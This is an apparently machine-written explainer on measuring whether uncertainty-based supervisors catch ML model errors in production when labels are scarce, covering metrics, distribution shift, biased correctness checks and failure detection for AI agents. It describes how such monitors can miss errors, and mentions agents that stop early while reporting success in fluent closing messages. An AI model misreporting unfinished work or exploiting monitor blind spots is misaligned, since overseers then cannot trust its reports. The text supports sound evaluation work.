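# Measuring whether an uncertainty-based supervisor works in production when few labels are available

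## What a supervisor does and why its mistakes are hard to see in production

An uncertainty-based supervisor, sometimes called a monitor, is software that sits between a machine-learning model and the system that acts on the model's predictions. Each input gets an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. The supervisor accepts predictions with low scores and rejects the others. When it rejects one, the system runs a fallback, such as stopping safely or asking a person.

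Engineers add supervisors because a neural network returns a prediction for every input, however strange. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, describe the contract between the network and the surrounding software as probabilistic, meaning that the software must expect some errors, though they may be rare. This approach draws on older safety engineering. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, imagined a car whose supervisor detects images unlike the training data and switches control to a "safe track", a program without machine learning that engineers could certify by conventional methods.

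Whether a supervisor is worth having depends on how many of the model's errors it catches and how many correct predictions it rejects. Both numbers are hard to measure in production.

### From an input to a decision

In a recent example from hospital audits, *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave patient records to AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, applies the clinical standard and returns a verdict with a percentage confidence. The verdict stands if the confidence reaches a cut-off; otherwise, the case goes to a human reviewer.

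Most supervisors follow the same sequence, usually written in terms of uncertainty rather than confidence:

1. An input x arrives.
2. The model makes a prediction.
3. The system computes an uncertainty score u(x).
4. The supervisor compares u(x) with a threshold t.
5. If u(x) < t, the system uses the prediction. If u(x) ≥ t, it discards the prediction and runs the fallback.

None of these steps uses the correct answer, because nobody has it yet. Developers choose t beforehand, usually by deciding how many correct predictions they are willing to reject.

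Fallbacks differ widely. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) mentions a car that turns on its warning lights and slowly stops, a diagnostic system that leaves the image to a doctor, and a customer service system that asks the user for more information before trying again. The choice of fallback affects evaluation as well as safety, because a doctor who reads the image also supplies a label (the correct answer for that input), while stopping the car produces no label.

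There are several ways to compute the uncertainty score. An image classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which produces one number between 0 and 1 for each class, and these numbers sum to 1. The score that takes the least computation is one minus the largest of them. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction many times, each time with a random selection of neurons switched off, and measures how much the results vary. A deep ensemble compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. For language models, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes scores based on the probabilities of the generated words and scores based on agreement among sampled answers. Semantic entropy combines the two. The system submits the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The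 score is high when the probability is spread over many groups. The system can also prompt the model for a confidence estimate, as in the hospital audit.

A high uncertainty score can have two causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, where the input itself is ambiguous. A handwritten digit may lie halfway between a 1 and a 4, for example, so that no amount of training would settle which one the writer meant. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which better training data would reduce. A Roman IV is clear to a person but new to a network that learned only Arabic numerals. The supervisor needs just one score that covers both causes. Because it only compares that score with a threshold, the score doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it rises with the chance of error.

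None of these scores cleanly separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Henriksson and colleagues tested the softmax score on a network that classified small colour photographs with 91.9% accuracy. They mixed in pictures from a second dataset and counted every prediction on those as an error. Some errors had scores so low that no threshold could have removed them without rejecting practically every prediction.

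### Four outcomes and five rates

A prediction is correct or wrong, and the supervisor accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. Researchers usually treat a wrong prediction as the positive case, much as a medical test treats disease as positive. Rejecting a wrong prediction is then a true positive, and accepting one is a false negative, or missed error. Rejecting a correct prediction is a false positive, or false alarm, and accepting one is a true negative.

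Suppose a model handles 10,000 inputs and gets 500 of them wrong. Its supervisor rejects 350 of the wrong predictions and 950 of the 9,500 correct ones.

| | Wrong predictions | Correct predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 350 | 950 (false alarms) | 1,300 |
| Accepted | 150 (missed errors) | 8,550 | 8,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Five rates follow from the table.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
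|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of wrong predictions that the supervisor rejects | 350 / 500 = 70% |
| False alarm rate | Share of correct predictions that the supervisor rejects | 950 / 9,500 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of rejected predictions that are wrong | 350 / 1,300 = 26.9% |
| Acceptance rate | Share of all inputs whose predictions the supervisor accepts | 8,700 / 10,000 = 87% |
| Supervised accuracy | Share of accepted predictions that are correct | 8,550 / 8,700 = 98.3% |

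Without the supervisor, the system would act on all 10,000 predictions and be right 95% of the time. With it, the system acts on 8,700 and is right 98.3% of the time. The fallback runs on the other 1,300, and nearly three quarters of those runs are unnecessary. Precision is this low, despite a false alarm rate of only 10%, because correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. This trade-off is probably worthwhile if the fallback is a glance from a clerk, but probably not if it stops a car on a motorway.

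### What the operator can count

In production, the operator of this system can count 1,300 rejections and 8,700 acceptances, the totals in the right-hand column of the first table. The operator can't fill in the columns for wrong and correct predictions without labels, so the acceptance rate is the only one of the five rates they know.

Very different supervisors can produce the same totals. A supervisor with a worthless score would in effect reject 13% of inputs at random. It would reject about 65 of the wrong predictions and 1,235 of the correct ones, leaving 435 errors among the 8,700 it accepts. Supervised accuracy would be 95%, the same as the model alone. Another supervisor might reject all 500 errors along with 800 correct predictions, so that every prediction it accepts is correct. An operator who counts only decisions would see 1,300 rejections and 8,700 acceptances in both cases.

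Developers should measure recall and the other rates on labelled test data before release, and those figures are useful for nominal data, meaning data from the conditions for which they built and tested the model. The figures can mislead under distribution shift, when production data differs from the test data. Weiss and Tonella measured the effect of such a shift on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They set the threshold on ordinary images so that the supervisor would reject about 1% of correct predictions. With the softmax score, the supervisor accepted 99% of ordinary test images, and supervised accuracy was 97%. On corrupted images it accepted 82%, and supervised accuracy fell to 84%. Anyone relying on the first result would have expected 3 errors in every 100 accepted predictions, but there were 16 on the corrupted images.

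In that experiment the acceptance rate fell too, and an operator could have noticed the fall without a single label. Other shifts leave less of a trace. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, distinguishes three types:

- In covariate shift the inputs change, which is visible without labels.
- In prior probability shift the outcomes become more or less frequent, which is partly visible.
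- In real concept drift the inputs look the same but the correct answers for them change, and only labels reveal it.

Fraud is the standard example of the third type. Criminals can change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to honest ones. The model then makes new errors on familiar-looking inputs, and there's no particular reason for the uncertainty score to rise.

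### Why labels are scarce

The people able to produce labels are often the ones whose time the model was supposed to save. To label one verdict in the hospital audit, a clinician would have to review the patient's record and apply the same standard as the agent. Doing this for all 8,700 accepted predictions in the example would defeat the purpose of automating the work.

In other fields, labels arrive without extra labeling work, but they arrive late. Solozobov gathers typical delays from earlier research. A bank learns that a card transaction was fraudulent after days or weeks, when the customer reports it. Insurance claims and clinical outcomes can take months or years to resolve. Solozobov calls the interval between a decision and its label the blind period. In regulated finance, the checks that institutions run on their own software lengthen the wait between suspecting a problem and confirming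 it, sometimes to six months or more. By then, the model and its incoming data may both have changed, so the labels may no longer reflect current conditions.

Sometimes a prediction can't be checked because acting on it changes the outcome. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) raises this problem for clinical systems, where the AI's recommendation may change what happens to the patient. If a doctor treats someone because of a warning and the illness doesn't develop, the warning may have been false, or the treatment may have worked. Fallbacks have a similar effect. When a car stops at the roadside because the supervisor rejected a prediction, no one finds out what would have happened if the system had used it. Human review of rejected predictions avoids this problem, but it provides labels only for those predictions, and the errors the supervisor misses are all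 among the predictions it accepts.

Errors are also rare, which limits what a small number of labels can show. In the example, 150 of the 8,700 accepted predictions are wrong, or about one in 58. A reviewer who checks 100 of them at random should expect to find one or two errors, and has about a 17% chance of finding none.

Perhaps for these reasons, little evidence from live systems has been published. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on all kinds of monitoring, not only uncertainty-based supervisors. Fifteen of the sources report missing labels as an obstacle. Of the 78 that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Readers will therefore rarely learn from the literature whether a supervisor works in their own setting.

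### The probability that nobody observes

People who complain that a supervisor has no "ground truth" can mean one of two things. They may mean that labels are missing, though in many settings an operator can buy them or wait for them. Or they may mean that the true probability that a given prediction is wrong is unknown. Labels don't reveal that probability, because a label shows only whether the prediction was right this time, not whether the chance of error was 2% or 40%. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2025) points out that this is as true of labelled test data as of production data.

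Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) had to invent worlds and write their rules to get exact probabilities for *ProbabilityBench*. One simulated company has a 12.3% chance of defaulting on its debts, given the information in the credit memo. The researchers can compute that figure because they know how often each hidden circumstance occurs and what follows from it. A real lender would see only whether the company defaulted.

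With real data, the nearest substitute is to check calibration, which means that predictions given an error probability of p are wrong in a share p of cases. For example, an evaluator collects all the predictions with a score of around 10% and checks whether about one in ten is wrong. Scores can fail this check badly. In the hospital audit by Chatrath and colleagues, Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, while their overall accuracy was between 70% and 72%. Even in the half of cases on which Gemini-3.1-Pro was most confident, only 74.5% of its verdicts were right.

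A supervisor can pass the calibration check and still be useless, because calibration describes groups of predictions, not individual ones. In the example, a score of 5% on all 10,000 inputs would be perfectly calibrated, since 500 of the predictions are wrong, but any threshold would accept all the inputs or reject them all. The check is also noisy. Dai and colleagues took the exact probabilities from two of their simulated worlds and estimated their calibration error across many subgroups, using sampled labels as one would with real data. The true error was zero, but the estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried, and it shrank as the sample grew.

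The second kind of missing truth matters less than the first for a supervisor, because a supervisor has to rank risky inputs above safe ones, and right-or-wrong outcomes are enough to test that. One common test measures how often a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Pignet and colleagues proved that, for tasks with two classes, a score does best on this test exactly when it ranks inputs by their true error probabilities, even though the evaluator never sees those probabilities. The result applies to unlimited labelled inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A test set can approximate this before release, but after a distribution shift an evaluator needs fresh labels from production.

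## How standard detection metrics can mislead

Most benchmarks of uncertainty scores use the pairwise test that Pignet and colleagues analysed. The test pairs wrong predictions with correct ones, and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs in which the wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty score. A high AUROC is desirable, but an operator can't tell from it how many errors will get past the supervisor or how often the fallback will run unnecessarily. The usual alternatives to AUROC also have problems.

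### AUROC, average precision and F1

Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every wrong prediction scores higher than every correct one. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest. If each wrong prediction is paired with each correct one, this area equals the share of pairs in which the wrong prediction scores higher, with ties counted as half. The supervisor in the 10,000-input example, with 70% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, gives one point on such a curve. If its score had only two values, one for rejected inputs and one for accepted inputs, its AUROC would be 0.80.

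Average precision summarises a similar sweep, with precision plotted against recall. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), evaluators prefer the area under this curve to AUROC on imbalanced datasets, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. A score no better than chance has an average precision roughly equal to the error rate, which would be 0.05 in the example, compared with an AUROC of 0.5.

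F1 describes a single threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as:

F1 = 2 × caught errors / (2 × caught errors + false alarms + missed errors)

The supervisor in the example has an F1 score of 700 / (700 + 950 + 150) = 0.39. F1 weights false alarms and missed errors equally, but in few real systems are the two equally harmful. A supervisor that caught only 150 of the 500 errors and raised 121 false alarms would also score 0.39, yet it would miss 350 errors instead of 150.

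### What happens when the error rate changes

Suppose the supervisor keeps its 70% recall and its 10% false alarm rate, but the model underneath it makes fewer errors, or more. For 10,000 inputs:

| Model's error rate | Missed errors | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15 | 995 | 3.4% | 0.06 |
| 5% | 150 | 950 | 26.9% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 600 | 800 | 63.6% | 0.67 |

AUROC is the same in all three rows because it compares pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction, so it doesn't depend on how common errors are in the stream. But the error rate matters a great deal to the person who handles the rejections. At a 5% error rate, about one rejection in four is a real error. At 0.5%, it's about one in 29, and reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking carefully.

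The same arithmetic limits the detector that Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* to flag failed runs by AI agents. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, its precision is 25% when 5% of runs fail and 6% when 1% do. They concluded that the detector should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

Precision and F1 do change with the error rate, but both improve as the model gets worse, as the table shows. Average precision has the same defect. A team that used F1 to compare supervisors across two models could prefer the system with four times as many undetected errors.

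AUROC can mislead in the same comparison. Suppose two supervisors both have a false alarm rate of 10%. The first has 80% recall on a model that gets 20% of its inputs wrong, so it misses 400 errors in 10,000 inputs. The second has 70% recall on a model that gets 5% wrong, so it misses 150. The first supervisor is the better detector, but its system is worse because more errors get through.

Some supervisors change the model they supervise. Monte Carlo dropout requires a model trained with dropout, and other methods change the training objective, so each of these methods creates its own set of errors to detect. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that a method could raise its AUROC by damaging the classifier in a way that adds easily detected errors. It also describes a less extreme case from published work. ConfidNet,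 a network that learns to estimate how much probability the classifier gave to the true class, had beaten a dropout baseline on AUROC for two standard sets of small photographs. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed the AUROC results, but dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and it scored higher than ConfidNet when they measured accuracy and error detection together.

Rounding can also distort AUROC. A very confident classifier produces softmax values so close to 1 that a computer rounds many of them to exactly 1, losing the order among those inputs. For one image classifier tested on the same images each time, the AUROC of the softmax score was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers.

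### Equal AUROC, different supervisors

An operator runs a supervisor at one threshold, but AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones that would reject half the traffic. Two supervisors for the model with 500 errors can therefore both have an AUROC of 0.75 and catch different numbers of errors at the same false alarm rate. Supervisor A gives half the errors higher uncertainty than every correct prediction and ranks the other half at random. Supervisor B spreads all the errors evenly among the most uncertain half of the correct predictions. At a false alarm rate of 10%, A catches 275 errors and B catches 100. At 50%, A catches 375 and B catches all 500. Which one is better depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate, which AUROC does not take into account.

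A supervisor with a perfect AUROC can still fail once its threshold is fixed. If every uncertainty score drops by the same amount in production, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same, but the supervisor may now accept every input.

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that raising the uncertainty score of one wrong prediction increases AUROC only if the score overtakes that of some correct prediction in the test set. The effect therefore depends on which other inputs the test set contains. A deployed supervisor, however, compares each score with a threshold, regardless of other inputs.

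### The case for AUROC

The best defence of AUROC is that ranking inputs by their true probability of error maximises it, as Pignet and colleagues proved. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong on one input and a 10% chance on another. AUROC depends only on cases where one prediction is wrong and the other is correct. The model is wrong on only the riskier input with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and on only the safer input with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Giving the riskier input the higher score is therefore right in six out of seven of these cases. For any two inputs with different risks, the riskier one is more likely to be the one the model gets wrong, so no ranking can beat the ranking by true risk.

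The theorem also explains why an unimpressive AUROC may be the best available. If half of all inputs carry a 40% risk of failure and the other half a 10% risk, a score that separates the two halves perfectly has an AUROC of only 0.70, because each half contains both failures and successes and no score can predict which inputs will fail.

Pignet and colleagues also tested how well AUROC works on finite data. They compared each score's AUROC with how closely its ranking matched the true one. On synthetic data, where they could compute the true probabilities, the correlation between the two was 0.95. On three real datasets, where they used disagreement among human annotators in place of the true probabilities, the correlations were 0.65, 0.83 and nearly 1. A higher AUROC therefore usually meant a better ranking, though the link was fairly loose on one dataset.

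The theorem assumes labelled inputs from the training distribution, which production data often doesn't provide. The few labelled inputs may be a biased sample, for example only the rejected ones. When the mix of inputs changes, a ranking that was nearly optimal on the test set may no longer be nearly optimal.

Language models illustrate that last problem, because a supervisor chosen on clear test questions can be a poor choice for users who ask vague ones. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, using 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. It compared the scores by their prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. Asking the model to state its confidence ranked second on the single-answer questions,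 with a ratio of 0.61, but fifteenth on a mixture of all three versions, with 0.32. The other 15 uncertainty scores also did worse on the mixture.

The theorem also doesn't by itself justify choosing one supervisor over another, because it identifies the best possible scores and real supervisors fall short of them. Two such supervisors can have the same AUROC but behave very differently at a given threshold, as A and B do.

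Sampling noise also makes the comparison harder. The size of the rarer group, whether successes or errors, limits the precision of an AUROC. For one of the larger agents that Naagarajan and Streif tested, only 11 runs succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for AUROC ran from 0.71 to 0.94. In most production systems errors are the rarer group, and if the labelling budget is only enough to find 11 of them, the AUROC will be similarly uncertain.

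### Combining the model and the supervisor in one curve

The measure that Jaeger and colleagues used to settle the ConfidNet case was the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. To draw the curve, an evaluator sorts the test inputs from most to least certain, accepts them one by one, and records the error rate among those accepted so far. This error rate is the selective risk:

selective risk = accepted errors / accepted inputs

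In the 10,000-input example, the curve passes through 150 / 8,700 = 1.7% at an acceptance rate of 87% and ends at 5% when the supervisor accepts everything. AURC is the average height of the curve. With c for the acceptance rate:

AURC = ∫₀¹ P(wrong | accepted) dc

A lower AURC is better. A more accurate model lowers the risk-coverage curve, and a better ranking usually does too. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended AURC as the main measure for detecting a classifier's errors.

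*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs, is meaningful at a single threshold but should not be averaged over all thresholds. At the left end of the risk-coverage curve, the supervisor has accepted very few inputs, so a single confident error raises the selective risk sharply. If one of the first ten accepted predictions is wrong, the selective risk at that point is 10%, however well the supervisor handles the other 9,990 inputs. The same error also counts at every later point on the curve.

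*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight of each error in AURC. An error on a given input has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs on which the model is less certain than on that input. The weight grows without limit as G approaches 1.

Traub and colleagues proposed dividing by all inputs instead, which gives what they call the generalized risk:

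generalized risk = accepted errors / all inputs

AUGRC = ∫₀¹ P(wrong and accepted) dc

AUGRC stands for the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. The weight of an error in it is simply G.

| Share of inputs with lower confidence (G) | Weight of an error in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

At a fixed threshold, the two risks hardly differ (150 / 8,700 = 1.7% and 150 / 10,000 = 1.5% in the example), but they measure different things. The 1.7% is the selective risk, the chance that a prediction is wrong given that the supervisor accepted it. A patient with an accepted diagnosis would want to know this number. The 1.5% is the chance that the next input will produce an undetected error. A supervisor can lower this second risk just by rejecting more inputs, even at random, but random rejection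 doesn't change the selective risk.

AURC gives heavy weight to confident errors. This can be defended because no practical threshold will catch them, but some may reflect problems with the images or labels. Traub and colleagues found an example in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared two systems, and AURC favoured the one with the less accurate classifier and the worse ranking. A few very confident errors, out of 446 in total, had pushed up the better system's curve, and many of the images involved were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. With a small labelled sample from production, one or two labelling mistakes might decide the comparison.

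AUGRC also has a simple formula in terms of AUROC and the model's accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

The first term is the penalty for imperfect ranking, and the second is what remains with a perfect ranking. A random score gives ½ × (1 − a). For the model with 5% errors and a supervisor with an AUROC of 0.80, AUGRC is 0.011, compared with 0.025 for random rejection. For the model with 20% errors, AUGRC is 0.044 if the supervisor has an AUROC of 0.85, the value for a two-valued score with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. AUGRC correctly ranks the first system as better, even though its AUROC is lower.

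Traub and colleagues ranked 13 uncertainty scores on six image datasets, first by AURC and then by AUGRC. The top three changed on five of the six datasets. Both sets of rankings were stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so the differences come from the choice of measure and not from noise. The experiment didn't test whether systems chosen by AUGRC do better in use.

If the model is fixed, a in the formula is fixed too, so AUGRC ranks supervisors in exactly the same order as AUROC. An operator choosing among supervisors that don't alter an existing model therefore gains nothing by switching from AUROC to AUGRC. AURC doesn't always give the same order as AUROC, even when the model is fixed. Traub and colleagues constructed two rankings of 20 predictions with equal accuracy and equal AUROC but different AURC. Pignet and colleagues claim that it does, but the formula they give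 for AURC is twice AUGRC.

AUGRC also averages over all acceptance rates from 0 to 100%, so it can't distinguish A from B at the threshold an operator will use. Traub and colleagues recommend it for developing and benchmarking methods, but they consider selective risk the informative metric for a system with a fixed threshold.

### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as errors

Many researchers test supervisors on a different task, out-of-distribution detection, which means telling inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't. In a typical experiment, they train a classifier on photographs of animals and vehicles, test it on similar photographs mixed with pictures of house numbers, and measure how well the supervisor's score separates the two sources. This is attractive because the source of each picture serves as its label, so nobody has to check any predictions.

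Labels that mark whether an input is unfamiliar are the wrong ones for evaluating a supervisor, which needs to catch the model's errors. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 images come from a new camera. The model gets 900 of those right and 100 wrong, and it makes another 400 errors on the 9,000 familiar images. A detector that flags exactly the new-camera images has an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Used as a supervisor, it rejects 900 correct predictions to catch 100 errors and misses the other 400. Its AUROC for detecting errors is about 0.55, barely better than chance.

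Detecting an unfamiliar input also detects a wrong answer when the input belongs to a class the model has never seen, because every answer the model can give is then wrong. A classifier that knows only apes and bears will misclassify any picture of a house number. But it may correctly classify an ape of an unfamiliar breed and misclassify a badly lit bear from the original dataset. Jaeger and colleagues make this point with a similar set of pictures, and add that when data changes gradually, nobody can say objectively where "unfamiliar" begins.

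Experiments by Jaeger and colleagues show how much the choice of test matters. They compared the plain softmax score with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation and had recently achieved leading results in out-of-distribution detection. The classifier recognized 100 kinds of object, and AURC was scaled to run from 0 to 1,000, where lower is better. Mahalanobis distance did better on objects from another dataset that were outside the 100 classes, scoring 222 against 255 for softmax. It did much worse on unfamiliar varieties of the known classes, scoring 158 against 70, and was also worse on corrupted images. Across the whole benchmark, no published method consistently beat softmax. These results use AURC, which has exaggerated weights, but Traub and colleagues recomputed most of the comparison with AUGRC and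 again found no method that beat softmax everywhere.

A good result in out-of-distribution detection is evidence about only one source of error, inputs unlike the training data. It is weak evidence for an operator whose model mostly fails on blurred or ambiguous versions of familiar inputs.

### When the correctness check is biased

All the measures so far require the evaluator to know which predictions are wrong. This is trivial for a classifier with a labelled test set, but not for a language model that answers in sentences, because differently worded answers such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can both be right. Researchers usually use a program to compare the model's answer with a reference answer and decide whether it is correct. The program may count overlapping words, compare numerical representations of the two texts, or use another language model as the judge.

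Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what happens to AUROC when this check makes mistakes. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, the damage is limited. Let p be the share of "correct" verdicts that are right and q the share of "wrong" verdicts that are right. Their result then simplifies to:

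measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

When p and q are both 90%, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every supervisor's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, apart from sampling noise.

The order does not hold if the correctness check and the uncertainty score share a bias. Santilli and colleagues studied this for answer length. A common uncertainty score multiplies the probabilities of all the words in the answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers look less certain. A common correctness check, ROUGE-L F1, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share, and lowers the score for any extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the six-word sentence above scores 0.29, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the check marks a correct answer as wrong. The answer's length also makes the uncertainty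 score high, so the evaluation records a successful detection.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores against seven correctness checks, across four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the scores changed with the check, most tellingly for two trivial scores that only measured the length of the answer. These did about as well as serious methods under checks based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

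Comparing the checks with human judgments helps show which to believe. Four people judged whether each of 450 answers from one model, 150 from each of three question sets, meant the same as the reference answer. The language-model judges agreed with these people best. Several of the overlap and similarity checks agreed poorly, and some showed no agreement at all at the cut-offs that earlier papers had used.

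This is decent evidence for using a language model as the judge, but it covers short factual questions with reference answers, which are usually unavailable in production. A judge can also share a bias with the supervisor, most obviously when the same model produces both the uncertainty score and the verdict. Santilli and colleagues advise checking any such judge against human labels before using it on a new task. An operator with a small labelling budget should probably reserve part of it for this check.

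### Simple baselines for failing agents

The length-counting scores belong to a wider class of tests that take almost no effort to run and compare the supervisor with a rule that cannot understand the task. In October 2026, Naagarajan and Streif ran such a test on AI agents that fail silently, meaning they stop before the job is done but report no error and write a fluent closing message.

One part of their study tested methods that name the step where a run went wrong. A rule that always named the last step was right on 67%, 88% and 96% of the failures in three of their test sets, and no method they tested did as well there. The rule scored well because most of these agents had given up. No single step had ruined the run, so the labelling convention marked the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. The researchers replayed the runs and could confirm a decisive step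 in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did about as well as chance. A published system did beat such rules on one test set from another benchmark, where it was right 52% of the time and the best rule based only on a step's position was right 16% of the time.

The other part is closer to a supervisor's job, which is to tell failed runs from successful ones. The agents served simulated airline and retail customers, and the final state of the database determined whether each run had succeeded. The detector measured how far the agent's internal activations were from those of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.787 on 660 runs, of which only 64 had succeeded. Counting the steps in each run gave 0.716, and transcript length gave 0.640. Step count alone therefore achieves three quarters of the detector's improvement over chance (0.5), so comparing the detector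 only with chance overstates how much it adds.

But the simple rules were unstable. Transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 on airline runs, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, and 0.456 on retail runs, where they didn't. The detector scored about 0.79 on both. Its overall AUROC was 0.679 after the researchers removed the statistical effect of length, so it was picking up something besides length. A detector based on the transcript's text was much less stable. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when the researchers changed the model that played the customer, even though the agent under test was the same.

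A language model used to judge whether each run had succeeded labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence ranked them no better than chance. The judge was a fairly small open model with a single prompt, so stronger judges may well do better. The hardest test used only runs without any tool error, 73 failures and 62 successes. On those runs, the activation detector's AUROC was 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720).

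## Scoring the model and the supervisor together

### Setting the threshold

All the counts in the 10,000-input example depend on the supervisor's threshold, which developers have to choose before release. A high threshold lets more errors through, and a low one causes more false alarms. Weiss and Tonella argue against trying many thresholds on labelled data and keeping the one with the best F1, because F1 depends on wrong predictions and developers don't know in advance which errors the model will make in production. The developers' validation data (labelled data kept out of training) contains the errors that the model makes in familiar conditions. Fog or a new camera will cause different errors, and a threshold that suits the old ones may miss them.

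Correct predictions on nominal data are a safer basis for the threshold, because they are plentiful and ordinary operation will produce more of the same kind. Weiss and Tonella therefore set the threshold from the false alarm rate alone. The developers decide what share ε of correct predictions they are willing to reject. They then place the threshold so that a share ε of the correct predictions in the validation data have uncertainty scores at or above it. With 9,500 correct predictions and ε = 10%, the threshold is the 950th highest score.

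The developers don't use recall to choose the threshold, so they have to accept whatever recall it gives. They also control the false alarm rate only while the data stays nominal. In one of Weiss and Tonella's own experiments, described below, a threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate produced nearly four times that rate on corrupted images.

### The supervised objective and the S-score

With the threshold fixed, Weiss and Tonella score the model and supervisor as one system. The system never uses rejected predictions, so they compute the model's existing quality measure only on accepted inputs, those with u(x) < t. They call this the supervised objective. For a classifier, it is the supervised accuracy, which is 98.3% in the example. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a steering angle, it could be the average squared error on accepted inputs.

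Supervised accuracy is easy to inflate, since a supervisor that accepts only the ten easiest inputs will probably score 100%. Weiss and Tonella therefore always report it with the acceptance rate, and they combine the two in the S-score. With a for supervised accuracy and d for the acceptance rate:

S_β = (1 + β²) × a × d / (β² × a + d)

The S-score is a weighted harmonic mean, like F1. At β = 1 the two rates count equally, and a smaller β gives more weight to accuracy. Unlike AUROC or AUGRC, it measures the system's performance at the threshold the system will use.

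| | a | d | S_β at β = 1 | S_β at β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| Supervisor in the example | 0.983 | 0.870 | 0.923 | 0.965 |
| Perfect supervisor | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.974 | 0.993 |

S_1 may help to rank supervisors, but it isn't enough to decide whether to use one. Here S_1 is higher with the supervisor switched off. Even a perfect supervisor, which rejects the 500 wrong predictions and nothing else, would only get the same S_1 as no supervisor, because swapping a and d leaves S_1 unchanged.

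At β = 0.4 the order reverses, though the model and the supervisor have made exactly the same decisions as before. Only the relative weight of errors and rejections has changed. When a and d are both close to 1, ranking systems by S_β is nearly the same as ranking them by this sum, lowest first:

(1 − a) + β² × (1 − d)

A rejection therefore counts roughly β² times as much as an undetected error. At β = 1 the two count equally, though hardly anyone who installs a supervisor would consider them equally bad. At β = 0.4 an error is about six times as bad as a rejection. The supervisor in the example scores the same as having no supervisor at β ≈ 0.48, where an error is a little over four times as bad as a rejection.

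So β is a statement about costs, and it would be clearer to state the costs directly. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) do so in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*. They give an undetected error a cost of 1 and a rejection a cost of ρ, somewhere between 0 and 1:

total cost = missed errors + ρ × rejections

Some comparisons come out the same for any ρ. If two supervisors for the same model reject equally many inputs, the one that catches more errors always has the lower total. The total is linear in ρ, so a supervisor with a lower total at both ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 also has a lower total everywhere in between. At ρ = 0 the total depends only on missed errors, and at ρ = 1 it is lower for the supervisor that accepts more correct predictions. If one supervisor misses fewer errors and also accepts more correct predictions, the team can choose it without agreeing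 on a value for ρ.

### Weiss and Tonella's experiments

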